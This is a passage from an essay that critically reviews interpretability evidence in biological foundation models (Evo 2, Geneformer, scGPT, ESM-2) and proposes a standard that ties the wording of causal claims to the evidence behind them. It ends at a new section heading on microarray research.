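Some supporters of this objection add that even a random projection roughly preserves distances (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma). That argument is weaker here, because a random projection onto only 10 dimensions typically gets a distance wrong by about 22%. But Goodfire trained its projection on the evolutionary distances themselves, so it could find a readable pattern much more precisely than a random projection would.

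The objection makes the result weak evidence that Evo 2 uses information about the species, but it doesn't rule out that the model does. Identifying the kind of organism a sequence comes from would help a model predict the rest of the sequence, and Goodfire suggests that Evo 2 does this. I wouldn't be surprised if that were right.

According to *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026), the data for a later stage of Evo 2's training include tags that spell out an organism's taxonomic classification, so the model may have learned part of the phylogenetic tree from these tags and not only from DNA.

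Goodfire does not report two comparisons that would show how much of the pattern depends on what Evo 2 learned. A researcher could train the same kind of projection on an untrained copy of Evo 2, and on the frequencies of the 340 possible sequences of one to four bases. If either projection reached a correlation of 0.9 on held-out branches, the pattern would be weak evidence about what Evo 2 learned.

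### A weaker reproduction

*(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* describes an attempt to reproduce the result in four and a half days on a single graphics processor. The attempt used 2,458 species and followed Goodfire's procedure where the original report gave enough detail.

| Comparison with evolutionary distance | Goodfire | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison of averages (rank correlation) | 0.80 | 0.105 |
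| Shortest path along the surface | 0.78 | 0.379 |
| Trained projection onto 10 dimensions | 0.98 | 0.504 |

The reproduction found the same general pattern, but all three correlations were much lower. According to its write-up, the most likely reason is the choice of species, which came from three files of training data and may cover the tree unevenly. Both figures in the last row describe the fit to training data, since Goodfire gives 0.98 for the training species and about 0.9 for held-out branches. The write-up's objection that this row is an unfair comparison rests on attributing the 0.98 to held-out branches, so the gap needs some other explanation.

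The number of samples might provide one. The write-up mentions five samples per genome, which would cover 20,000 bases, or 0.5% of a 4-million-base genome. If coverage was that low, each species average would be much noisier than Goodfire's.

### What an intervention on Evo 2 could look like

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes a suitable kind of test. Ordinary steering moves an activation in a straight line from $h_A$ to $h_B$. Manifold steering moves it along the curved surface instead. If $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the two positions on the surface, and $s$ turns a position into an activation, the two methods are

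$$\text{Linear:}\quad h' = (1-t)\,h_A + t\,h_B$$

$$\text{Manifold:}\quad h' = s\big((1-t)\,u_A + t\,u_B\big)$$

where $t$ goes from 0 to 1. Suppose the surface is a circle of radius 1, and the two activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Halfway along the straight line is (0.5, 0.5), which is inside the circle, where natural activations never occur. Halfway along the circle is (0.71, 0.71). Staying on the surface therefore reduces the risk that an effect comes from an activation the model never produces.

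The paper tests the connection in both directions. It steers activations along the surface and checks whether the outputs change along a matching curve. It also searches for edits that make the outputs follow that curve and checks whether the edited activations stay near the surface.

For Evo 2, a researcher could run the model on DNA from one species, move the activation towards that of another species, and check whether the predictions shift towards the second species' codon preferences. Moves of the same size along other directions would serve as controls. To test whether "evolution" is the right label, the researcher could choose two target species with similar base composition but very different ancestry. If moving towards either species changes the predictions in the same way, the model probably uses base composition, and the evolutionary tree is the researcher's interpretation.

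### A feature for viral DNA

One of the SAE features from Arc's work on Evo 2 responds to prophages, stretches of viral DNA that have become part of a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested that feature on its own set of genomes. In some genomes the feature was active in the prophages and quiet elsewhere. In others it was noisy throughout, or active mostly in places with no prophage.

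On the benchmark, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, a detector based on the feature scored 0.636, and a neural network classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680. So the feature carries a lot of information about prophages, but the label "prophage" fits it better in some genomes than in others. Like the evolutionary distances, this result is evidence of what a researcher can read from Evo 2, not of whether or how Evo 2 uses that information.

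### Gene regulation in single-cell models

Geneformer and scGPT learn from measurements of how active each gene is in millions of individual cells. Many researchers hope that such models learn which genes regulate which. Regulation has a direction, because one gene produces a protein, called a transcription factor, that switches other genes on or off. Co-expression only means that two genes tend to be active in the same cells, which can happen because one regulates the other or because a third regulates both.

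Attention heads assign a weight to each pair of genes, and some researchers take a high weight to mean that one gene regulates the other. Kendiukhov tested this with data from CRISPRi, a technique that silences a chosen gene. If the weights reflect regulation, they should help predict which other genes respond to the silencing. The predictions are measured by AUROC, the probability that a gene that responded has a higher score than one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

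The evaluation has five families of tests, each aimed at a different way for the attention weights to look better than they are.

| Test | What it could rule out | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare attention with simple facts about each gene | That a good score requires knowing about pairs of genes | Simple facts scored 0.81–0.88; attention and correlation scored about 0.70 |
| Add attention to those simple facts | That attention holds extra information which a direct comparison hides | Adding attention changed the score by −0.0004 |
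| Correct for each gene's activity | That attention matches known regulation for reasons unrelated to activity levels | Attention lost about 76% of its above-chance match; correlation lost about 9% |
| Remove attention heads and other components | That predictions depend on the heads that best match known regulation | Removing the top 50 heads caused no significant loss |
| Repeat in other cells and with other perturbations | That the pattern is a quirk of one cell line | Simple facts also won in a second cell line |

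The simple facts are a gene's average activity, how much that activity varies, and how often the measurement misses the gene. Variation alone scored 0.881. It can score this high without any information about regulation, because some genes respond to almost any disturbance. Suppose that, when 280 genes are silenced in turn, one gene responds to 100 of the silencings and another responds to 2. A list that ranks the first above the second every time will usually be right.

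A weak predictor can still contribute something new, so the more decisive test is whether adding attention to the simple facts improves prediction. Kendiukhov ran this test on 559,720 pairs, each consisting of a silenced gene and a gene that might respond. The simple facts together scored 0.895, and adding attention or correlation did not raise the score. Results were essentially the same in harder versions that tested on genes or silencing experiments the predictor had not seen.

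The effect of correcting for activity is less clear. In one analysis, the correction lowered attention's match with TRRUST, a database of known regulation, from 0.66 to 0.54. Elsewhere, the preprint reports that 97% of the same kind of signal survives. The main text gives both figures without explaining the difference. In a separate check, Kendiukhov matched each responding gene with five that had similar activity but didn't respond. Attention scored 0.609, so it could tell them apart to some extent, but it again added nothing to the simple facts.

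Repeating the analysis in different cells changed how attention compared with correlation but not how either compared with the simple facts. In RPE1 cells, from the retina, attention scored 0.748 and correlation 0.658, but the simple facts scored 0.942, and adding attention to them raised that score by only 0.0001. When experimenters switched genes on in leukaemia cells instead of silencing them, attention scored 0.55 and correlation 0.65. A researcher who had tested only RPE1 cells might have mistaken attention's lead over correlation for evidence that attention captures regulation.

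Pooling different kinds of cell may make attention look worse than it is, because averaging across them can hide a regulatory link that operates in one kind. When Kendiukhov calculated links separately within groups of similar cells, the match with known regulation in brain data improved by up to 1.85 times. Better agreement with a database is not evidence that the links predict what silencing a gene will do.

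### What the ablations add

Four of the five families of tests compare the attention weights with data about cells. They show whether a researcher can learn about regulation by reading the weights. Only the ablations test whether the model uses the weights in its predictions.

Besides removing heads, Kendiukhov made selected heads attend equally to every gene, which destroys their attention pattern but keeps the size of their output. This again caused no significant loss, though here too the scores may have come from too early a layer. These tests cover only Geneformer, because scGPT lacks a comparable way to switch off heads.

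Kendiukhov acknowledges that the preprint has no decisive positive control, meaning a case where regulation is known to be present and the whole procedure finds it. Without one, a negative result could mean that the test missed regulation that was there. Kendiukhov argues that the procedure has some sensitivity, because it detects other differences, such as those between cell types. A stronger check would be to simulate cells from a known regulatory network, train a model that demonstrably uses that network, and see whether the tests detect it.

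### An atlas of 107,000 features

Researchers can also look for regulation outside the attention weights. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained SAEs on every layer of Geneformer and scGPT and found 82,525 active features in Geneformer and 24,527 in scGPT. To label each feature, Kendiukhov checked whether the 20 genes that activate it most strongly share an annotation in any of five databases. This method labeled 52% of the Geneformer features and 31% of the scGPT features.

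Some of the study's larger claims about these features depend on the counting method. Kendiukhov writes that Geneformer represents at least 82,525 concepts in 1,152 dimensions, a compression of more than 70 times, but that total combines the counts from 18 layers, each with its own 1,152 dimensions. Each layer's SAE has four times as many features as dimensions (4,608) because Kendiukhov chose that size.

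The study also reports that 99.8% of the Geneformer features are invisible to a standard linear method, which finds the 50 directions along which activations vary most. A feature counted as visible only if its cosine similarity with one of those directions was above 0.7. A feature spread equally over three of those directions would have a similarity of 0.58 with each, so it would count as invisible even though the method captures it completely.

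To test whether Geneformer uses its learned features, Kendiukhov ablated 50 well-annotated features in layer 11, one at a time, and compared the change in the output for genes that share the feature's annotation with the change for all other genes. The median ratio was 2.36, and 30 of the 50 features had a ratio above 2. The highest was 114.5, but a ratio can become very large when the change for the other genes is close to zero.

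The result shows that changing these features changes what Geneformer computes, but it is weaker evidence that their labels are correct. A feature gets its label from the genes where it is most active, so ablating it changes the activations at those genes more than elsewhere. Part of that change can pass directly to the output for the same genes, giving a ratio above 1 even if no later layer uses the feature as a representation of a biological process. Comparing each feature with others that are active on the same genes but have different labels would help distinguish these explanations.

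In scGPT, the same test gave a median ratio of 0.98, and none of the 50 features had a ratio above 2. The test itself may have failed, because the researchers had not saved the original gene activity values and instead gave every gene a value of 1, an input scGPT would not normally receive.

### Testing the features against silenced genes

The atlas study then looked at cells in which experimenters had silenced one of 100 genes, 48 of them transcription factors. In 92 of the 100 cases, at least one Geneformer feature changed significantly. But the features that changed matched the factor's known targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors. If the test has a false-positive rate of 5%, chance would produce two or three matches.

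Kendiukhov repeated this with SAEs trained on a wider range of tissues and got 5 matches out of 48. None of the original three matches was among them, which suggests that the improvement was mostly noise. Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer rather than the SAEs. This is plausible but too strong, because the old and new SAEs had the same design, the database of known targets is incomplete, and each silenced gene changed only about 2.5 features on average.

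Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, traced how features affect one another by ablating a feature in one layer and recording which features changed in later layers. The main Geneformer experiment produced 52,116 links from 120 starting features. About 80% had a negative sign, meaning that removing the first feature weakened the second. The preprint calls these links inhibitory, but in ordinary usage they are excitatory, because the first feature was supporting the second.

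These interventions show that later layers respond to the features. About 53% of the links between labelled features connect features that share an annotation. With SAEs trained on several tissues, the share was 68.8% for leukaemia cells and 68.5% for a mixture of healthy cells. The share therefore seems to depend more on the SAE than on the cells, so the choice of SAE influences the explanation.

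Kendiukhov turned the links into predictions about pairs of genes and checked 282,250 pairs against the silencing data. The predicted direction of change was right 56.4% of the time. The predicted size of the change had almost no relation to the real size, with a rank correlation of 0.038. The predicted targets included more responding genes than expected, at the 5% level, for 36 of the 599 silenced genes. Chance alone would give about 30.

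Even 56.4% may overstate the success, because 50% is the right baseline only if rises and falls are equally common in either the predictions or the data. Suppose that 80% of the predictions are falls, and 60% of the real changes are falls. Guesses with no information about individual genes would then agree with the data

$$0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.56$$

or 56% of the time. The 60% is invented, but shuffling the predictions among the genes would give the correct baseline.

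Together, the two studies show that Geneformer's later layers respond to features with biological labels, but that the links between those features are almost useless for predicting what happens when someone silences a gene in a real cell.

### How independent the evidence is

Kendiukhov is the sole author of all three preprints. They share models and much of their silencing data, and the circuit study reuses the SAEs from the atlas. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between three separate groups would be.

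Results from other groups support the claim that SAEs find features with biological labels. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* trained SAEs on Geneformer, scGPT and scFoundation, and found both biological signals and technical ones, which come from the way a laboratory measured the cells. *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* found that about 64% of SAE features in the model AIDO.Cell had significant biological annotations, compared with about 34% for the raw activations. Neither paper tests Kendiukhov's finding that SAE features fail to capture regulation.

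That finding also has some outside support. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) cites a separate benchmark in which single-cell foundation models did no better than simpler methods at predicting the effects of perturbations. The benchmark tested the models' predictions, not their internal features, so it makes the negative result more believable but doesn't confirm the explanation for it.

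### Features in protein models

Work on protein models has labeled many more features than it has tested by intervention. Simon and Zou's InterPLM matched SAE features to annotations in a protein database, but it also included a steering experiment. In proteins such as collagen, every third residue is glycine. Simon and Zou raised features associated with this pattern at one glycine, and ESM-2 assigned a higher probability to glycine at other positions in the pattern. They had not edited those positions, so the effect can't be the edit passing straight to the output at the same residue. Later layers must have carried it along the sequence.

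Adams and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, also trained SAEs on ESM-2. They found some features that are active across many kinds of protein and others specific to one family. They used linear probes to find which features predict properties such as where a protein goes in the cell and how well it withstands heat. Some of the most predictive features corresponded to known causes of those properties. Probing in this way is good for generating hypotheses, but it doesn't test whether ESM-2 uses those features.

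Gujral and colleagues (2025) reported in PNAS that many SAE features from ESM-2 are closely associated with terms in Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes and proteins do. They used the language model Claude to describe the features and found them easier to interpret than ESM-2's neurons. Their main results also concern how features are labeled.

| Study | Main source of the labels | Intervention on the model |
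|---|---|---|
| Simon and Zou | Protein database | Steering spread a glycine pattern to other positions |
| Adams and colleagues | Linear probes and inspection | None among the main results |
| Gujral and colleagues | Gene Ontology and Claude | None among the main results |
| Villegas Garcia and Ansuini | Protein database | Steering two zinc-finger features produced some partial matches |
| Hinjos and Urcelay | Protein database | Clamping a zinc-finger feature produced no complete motifs |

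The glycine result is the clearest of these, probably because the pattern is simple. A model can continue it by adding one kind of amino acid at regular intervals, whereas a zinc finger requires several residues in a particular arrangement. The thousands of features with database labels may not all respond to steering as well as the glycine features did.

### What the model uses and what is true of nature

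Interventions may show that a protein model uses an unfamiliar feature, but that alone establishes nothing about proteins. As Posner and colleagues put it, interpretability is about the model and not the world. Whether a model uses a pattern and whether the pattern holds in nature are separate questions, and any combination of answers is possible:

| | The pattern holds in nature | The pattern does not hold in nature |
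|---|---|---|
| The model uses it | A zinc direction that marks real binding sites and affects predictions | A shortcut that happens to work on the training data |
| The model does not use it | Evolutionary distance, if it is only a by-product in Evo 2 | An artefact of the analysis |

A model can make good predictions without learning the laws behind them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer that accurately predicted the orbits of planets. When they adapted it to new physics tasks, such as predicting the forces on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity. It behaved as if it had learned separate rules of thumb for different tasks.

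It is easy to see how this could happen. For a planet moving in a circle at constant speed, each coordinate follows the rule

$$x_{t+1} = 2\cos(\omega)\,x_t - x_{t-1}$$

where $\omega$ is the angle the planet moves through at each step. If the angle is 30 degrees, and the last two values of $x$ were 1 and 0.866, the next is $1.732 \times 0.866 - 1 = 0.5$, which is exactly right. The rule doesn't mention mass or force. A model could estimate $\omega$ from the planet's recent positions and predict the orbit perfectly.

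An intervention on such a model could show that it uses a feature for $2\cos(\omega)$. The feature would pass every test of use. But if the star became four times as heavy, the planet would have to move twice as fast to stay in a circular orbit at the same distance, and a physicist could not predict this from the rule. Vafa and colleagues did not report finding this particular rule, and real orbits are not perfect circles, but the example shows that a model can use a feature that does not capture the underlying physical law.

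Protein models may rely on shortcuts too. Goodfire cites Zhang and colleagues (2024), who found that protein language models predict which amino acids interact by using memorized short local motifs rather than modeling how the whole protein folds. A feature for such a motif could be an important part of the model and still mislead a biologist about why two amino acids interact.

### Why a scientific claim needs a test on the world

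An intervention inside a model changes a number in a computer. To test whether a feature reflects something in nature, a researcher has to use it to predict an observation that the model's training data could not have supplied, and then check the prediction by making that observation.

Suppose an unfamiliar feature seems to mark a new kind of zinc-binding site. A laboratory could make 20 proteins where the feature is active and 20 similar ones where it isn't, then test them for zinc binding without telling the testers which are which. If 12 of the first group and 3 of the second bind zinc, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in the predicted direction about 0.4% of the time. The laboratory could then replace the residues the feature marks. If binding disappears while the protein still folds, those residues are probably responsible.

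This experiment doesn't depend on whether the model uses the feature, so a feature that the model ignores could still lead to a real discovery. For a biologist who only wants to know about zinc, the laboratory test matters more than the test of whether the model uses the feature. A claim that the model identified the new site and relies on it needs both tests.

In the single-cell work, the comparison with silenced genes comes closest to a real-world test, because its data come from experiments on cells. Kendiukhov's predictions mostly failed this test. A comparable test for Evo 2 would use the model to place a newly sequenced group of bacteria whose placement standard methods disagree on, then check the result against independent evidence.

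None of the features discussed here has yet led to a confirmed laboratory finding. The nearest case is in InterPLM, where Simon and Zou found a feature for the Nudix box, a short motif in a family of enzymes. The feature was active in a protein whose entry in one database did not list the motif, and a second database that already listed it confirmed that the motif was there.

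## What a shared standard would ask of a paper

A researcher who writes "the model encodes zinc binding" could have run a probe, an ablation or a laboratory experiment. Readers often can't tell which, because papers use the same verbs for very different evidence. A shared standard would set the minimum evidence required for each wording.

### How papers word their claims now

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked how often papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. One such assumption is that patching a direction does not act through a pathway that is normally dormant. If it does, the patch can have an effect even when the model does not normally use that direction. A paper that reports only the size of the effect leaves this assumption unstated.

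A review of 10 papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing found that none had a section setting out its assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five papers treated a validation score, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, as if it established the causal claim. Three discussed the limits of their score but did not separate the score from the assumptions. The other two, including Makelov and colleagues' study of patching, were about how such scores can mislead.

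One person did all the coding, and Lin and Liu chose the papers to cover different methods, so the counts don't estimate how common the problem is. Even if they had drawn the 10 papers at random, finding no such section in any of them would be consistent with about a quarter of all papers having one.

In a second audit, two people independently coded 30 papers and again recorded no section on assumptions. But they saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method, and an abstract doesn't list a paper's sections. The result shows that abstracts omit these assumptions, but it gives almost no evidence about the main text. Lin and Liu acknowledge that the audit didn't cover the full text, yet they still describe the absence of such sections as their robust finding.

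The coders also disagreed quite often. Cohen's kappa measures how far their agreement exceeds chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of papers they labelled the same way and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Question | Same label | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of claim does the abstract make? | 80% | 0.56 |
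| Does the paper state its assumptions? | 57% | 0.26 |
| Does it include a test that could refute the claim? | 77% | 0.52 |
| Does a validation score stand in for the assumptions? | 77% | 0.43 |

For the question about assumptions, these figures imply that chance would produce about 42% agreement. Lin and Liu argue that the low kappa supports their case, because clearly stated assumptions would be easy to recognise. But the low kappa could equally mean that the coding rules were unclear. In a later recoding of the same papers, the kappa for this question was only 0.08.

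Lin and Liu found that a validation score stood in for the assumptions in 19 of 30 papers when they settled disagreements in the paper's favour, and in 26 when they settled them against it. The 19 included all six SAE papers but only two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that published work on patching illusions has made researchers more careful, which is plausible, but seven papers are too few to show it.

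In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues placed the wording of each claim and the method behind it on Pearl's ladder of causation. They put "predicts" on the rung for association, "mediates" on the rung for intervention, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" on the rung for counterfactuals. The wording was on a higher rung than the method in 53.5% of the claims. In 12.4% it was two rungs higher, as when someone trains a probe and writes that the model "encodes" a property. Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the text, so lack of space doesn't explain the gap.

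Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main ratings in a session with human oversight. When seven models, including Opus 4.5, rated the same claims from fixed instructions, the share of overstated claims ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%. The rating rules ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted as "encodes". No method in the sample reached the counterfactual rung, so any claim with a verb from that rung automatically counted as overstated. The published counts show that at least 86 of the 99 overstated claims were of this kind. The study therefore mainly measures how often researchers use certain verbs, and Joshi and colleagues say it should not be cited as evidence that the underlying findings are unreliable.

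Their own materials show how easily the meanings of these verbs shift. The instructions for raters put "encodes" on the counterfactual rung, but the checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. An author who followed the checklist could use "encodes" to report a probe result and then receive the worst possible score from the raters. It would be simpler for a standard to avoid the word than to define it.

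### Disclosing assumptions and alternatives

Lin and Liu's proposal, adapted from econometrics, applies to any paper that uses causal language. The abstract would state whether the claim is causal or only an association and, if it is causal, name the method meant to support it. The main text would list the assumptions in a numbered section, give reasons to believe them, and discuss how the conclusions would change if they were false.

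They also want authors to test or stress at least one core assumption. But their detailed rules accept a statement of what finding would count against each assumption, so an author could follow them without running any new test. A shared standard should still require at least one actual test, because listing assumptions takes little effort.

The assumptions an author must list depend on the claim. Lin and Liu say that SAE studies assume, among other things, that the dictionary recovers the model's true directions and that its features don't break down into smaller ones. Leask and colleagues' experiments count against both. But a researcher who says only that removing a zinc feature makes certain predictions worse needs neither assumption. They become necessary when the researcher calls the feature one of the model's own units.

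Joshi and colleagues ask authors to state the quantity they are estimating, the interventions they used, and the other explanations that fit the evidence equally well. Their checklist also covers what the authors varied to test robustness and where the claim stops applying. If the wording is stronger than the evidence, the authors can improve the method or weaken the wording.

They add that different tasks can tolerate different amounts of ambiguity. In the earlier model, the output is the sum of a cysteine number and a histidine number. A researcher who wants to raise the zinc score can use either the two original directions or the single combined one, but someone who wants to change how the model treats cysteines without affecting histidines has to separate the two. A paper could therefore be precise enough for one use of a feature and too vague for another.

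### Testing claims and keeping them open to review

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Under this standard, researchers would state what result would refute their claim, and the claim would have to hold up when other people repeat the work and predict what the model will do in new situations.

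Their main example is a translation model trained on texts in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form could represent "doctor" or "male". No number of tests on similar texts could distinguish these two readings. That requires a test on a sentence with a female doctor, where the readings predict different results. Thioredoxins provide the same kind of test for the zinc direction, because they have the cysteine pattern without the zinc.

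Lee and colleagues grade four families of methods. One is concept bottleneck models, which are networks that first predict concepts chosen by experts and then use those concepts to produce an answer.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

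These grades come with no explanation of how they were assigned, and some of them are hard to defend. Kendiukhov's tests of single-cell models could have supported the claim that attention weights capture gene regulation but counted against it, so a claim about attention can be falsifiable. Falsifiability is a property of a particular claim rather than of a whole family of methods.

Probing does at least as well as any other method in the table, although a probe can't show that a model uses the information the probe decodes. The claim that zinc binding is decodable can be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Those three requirements are good tests of a paper's claim, but a standard also needs a rule about which claims the evidence supports.

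Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, focus more on what happens after publication. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study later concluded that both were partly right, but that their results were impossible to compare because their experimental methods differed.

One proposal is a public platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and criticism at any time. Guidelines would come from these discussions and stay open to revision. The platform would also record which experiments, assumptions and earlier claims each new claim depends on. If someone found that a zinc feature disappears when the SAE is retrained, other researchers could look up every claim that depended on the feature reappearing.

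Lan and colleagues offer sample guidelines, not a finished list of rules. They ask researchers to follow a probe with an intervention, run the method on null baselines, and test random cases as well as favourable ones. They also warn that a study can pass a checklist and still be poor.

Barez and colleagues find proposals like this largely conceptual and offer specific measures instead. They want researchers to report whether a method's scores match the effects of interventions, how much of a behaviour it explains, how stable the results are, whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific, and whether the explanation helps people.

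Exact formulas have problems too. Barez and colleagues measure specificity by dividing the effect on the target behaviour by the total effect on the target and all the control behaviours. Suppose removing the zinc direction has an effect of 0.30 on zinc sites and 0.02 on one control behaviour, which gives a specificity of 0.30/0.32, or 0.94. With ten controls that each show an effect of 0.02, it falls to 0.30/0.50, or 0.60, even though the feature is no less specific. Researchers could therefore meet a threshold more easily by testing fewer controls. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that other measures may suit some cases better and that any thresholds need calibration.

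### Wordings and the evidence they need

The closest thing to a graded standard so far is a website called Mechanistic Validity. Its page on verdicts, Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts*, sorts claims into five tiers:

- Proposed: the claim is precise and falsifiable, but nobody has tested it causally.
- Causally suggestive: removing the component damages the behaviour more than removing a random component of the same size.
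- Mechanistically supported: the component is also sufficient and specific, and the result repeats under different conditions.
- Triangulated: methods with different assumptions agree.
- Validated: within a stated scope, the explanation is complete and has made a new quantitative prediction that came true.

There are separate verdicts for claims that the evidence contradicts and for claims where several explanations fit the evidence equally well. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of SAE features places the class between "proposed" and "causally suggestive". A few strong features rate higher. For most features, nobody has shown that another method finds the same feature, that it reappears after retraining, or that its label is better than the alternatives.

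A single ladder doesn't suit scientific models well. A feature that reveals a new kind of zinc-binding site would be a discovery about proteins even if the model never used it, and no tier on the ladder describes that result. The table below instead lists separate requirements for each wording of a claim. It combines the proposals above with the tests in earlier sections, and nobody has tried it on a set of real papers.

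| Permitted wording | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| X is **decodable** from the activations | A probe or feature predicts X on held-out data. The paper also reports how well the same method does on an untrained copy of the model and on simple properties of the input. |
| Changing the feature **affects** Y | An edit of a stated kind and size changes Y on held-out inputs more than matched control edits do. |
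| The feature **is used for** X | The feature varies with X on natural inputs. Changing it within its natural range has the predicted effect, mostly on X, and a control with shuffled labels does not reproduce most of that effect. The effect passes through components that respond to the feature in the unmodified model. |
| The feature **is the model's unit for** X | The evidence for "is used for", plus a stated set of rival descriptions and a test on which this one does better. The feature also reappears when the researcher repeats the search from a different random start. |
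| The feature **reflects a fact of nature** | The feature predicts an observation that the model's training data could not have supplied, and the observation confirms it. Evidence of use is not required. |

Every claim should also name the model, the layer and the kind of input. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Anatomy* has a similar template, with separate fields for the component, the behaviour, the scope and the strength of the verdict. A paper that uses causal wording would list its assumptions and test at least one, as Lin and Liu propose.

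The row for "is the model's unit for" is the hardest to satisfy. Sometimes nobody can satisfy it, as with the cysteine and histidine numbers, where no experiment favours either description. The paper would then report only that the output depends on the sum.

The last row is fairly easy to satisfy for a familiar concept such as zinc binding. Experimentally confirmed binding sites in held-out protein families can supply the observation, because ESM-2 was trained only on sequences. An unfamiliar feature would need a new experiment.

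Some earlier results show how the table would work. Goodfire could say that evolutionary distance is decodable from Evo 2 once it had reported the comparison with an untrained copy. Villegas Garcia and Ansuini compared their two zinc-finger features with random ones, which supports the claim that raising the pair affects how often zinc-finger matches appear. Kendiukhov's ablations in Geneformer don't yet support "is used for", because they lacked matched controls.

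### Rewriting a claim about zinc

Consider an invented sentence from an abstract:

> We show that protein language models encode zinc binding in a single feature, revealing the mechanism by which they recognise metal-binding sites.

Suppose the researchers had the evidence from the earlier worked example, which came from one layer of one version of ESM-2. Removing the zinc direction did far more damage at zinc sites than elsewhere, and far more than removing matched features did.

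Almost every part of the sentence goes beyond this. "Protein language models" turns one model into a whole class, and "metal-binding" turns one metal into all of them. "A single feature" and "the mechanism" both imply that the researchers have ruled out alternatives. "Encode" could mean several of the wordings in the table. A version that fits the evidence would be:

> In one version of ESM-2, removing a feature active at zinc-binding sites damages predictions mainly at those sites.

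This version is shorter than the original, so an abstract's word limit does not justify the longer wording. The main text would give the numbers, the layer and the protein families, and explain how the researchers chose the controls.

The researchers can't yet write that the model uses the feature for zinc binding. The direction fitted to shuffled labels reproduced two-thirds of the effect, whereas Eftekharizadeh's rule for a similar control allowed less than half. They also haven't traced the route by which the effect reaches the output. If a better direction passed both tests, and removing it left predictions for thioredoxins unharmed, the abstract could say:

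> One version of ESM-2 uses this feature to predict the amino acids that bind zinc.

A paper whose only evidence is a probe would report that zinc binding can be decoded from a layer's activations, and add that it had not tested whether the model uses this information.

### Conflicts over necessity and stability

The proposals conflict over when to call a component "necessary". Joshi and colleagues' instructions treat the word as an overstatement when the evidence is that removing the component damages a behaviour. Mechanistic Validity calls this kind of evidence necessity and requires it before a claim can leave the lowest tier. The disagreement is partly about whether the word refers to an average effect or to what would have happened on one particular input. Authors can avoid it by reporting the average damage and leaving the word out.

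The conflict over stability is more serious. Mechanistic Validity argues that if an SAE doesn't produce the same result twice, the result can't be valid. Barez and colleagues likewise want key claims to survive a change of random seed. But the cysteine and histidine example showed that two training runs can find different directions that the model does use. The table therefore requires stability only for the claim that a feature is *the* model's unit. A researcher who claims that the model uses a direction must still show that the effect of that direction, held fixed, repeats on new data.

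### Whether to require an intervention

The most important disagreement is about papers that contain no intervention. Lin and Liu would exempt papers that describe their results without causal language. Joshi and colleagues also let authors weaken the claim instead of strengthening the method. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* similarly argues that authors shouldn't need to inflate a limited result to get it published.

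Other proposals are stricter. Lan and colleagues list a lack of causal validation as a separate pitfall, and Barez and colleagues include tests of necessity, sufficiency and specificity in their recommended protocol. Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* is the strictest. Under it, researchers would register a prediction before generating the test data, test it on models they had not yet examined, and then intervene with proper controls.

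The argument for requiring an intervention is about incentives. A good ablation study can take weeks, while changing "uses" to "is decodable" takes a few seconds. If journals accept either, many researchers will just change the wording, and the literature could fill up with features that nobody has tested with an intervention. The careful wording may not help readers much, because those who see "zinc binding is decodable" next to a striking picture may still conclude that the model uses it.

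But a general requirement for interventions would also apply to papers that make no claim about whether the model uses the feature, such as one presenting a detector of zinc-binding sites. An ablation would not show whether the detector works on new proteins. The requirement could also encourage superficial interventions. Someone could set a feature to zero without a matched control, see the output change, and report that they had met the standard. Readers might trust that result more than a carefully conducted probe, even though zeroing almost any active feature would change the output.

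For these reasons, limiting the wording is the better rule. It also fits the weaker form of the use criterion, which requires evidence from interventions only when researchers claim that a feature is part of how a model works. Forbidding vague claims as well as exaggerated ones can reduce the incentive problem. Lin and Liu would not accept an abstract that readers could take as either causal or not. The abstract of a paper based on a probe would then have to say that nobody has tested whether the model uses the feature, and researchers who disliked that sentence would have a reason to run the test.

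## How a scientific community could adopt the standard

A rule about wording has no effect unless someone checks the wording and can reject the paper. Other sciences faced this problem when a new technology began producing findings faster than anyone could verify them. Five of their attempts at a shared standard are useful comparisons, and four of these have later figures on how well researchers complied.

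### Disclosure in microarray research

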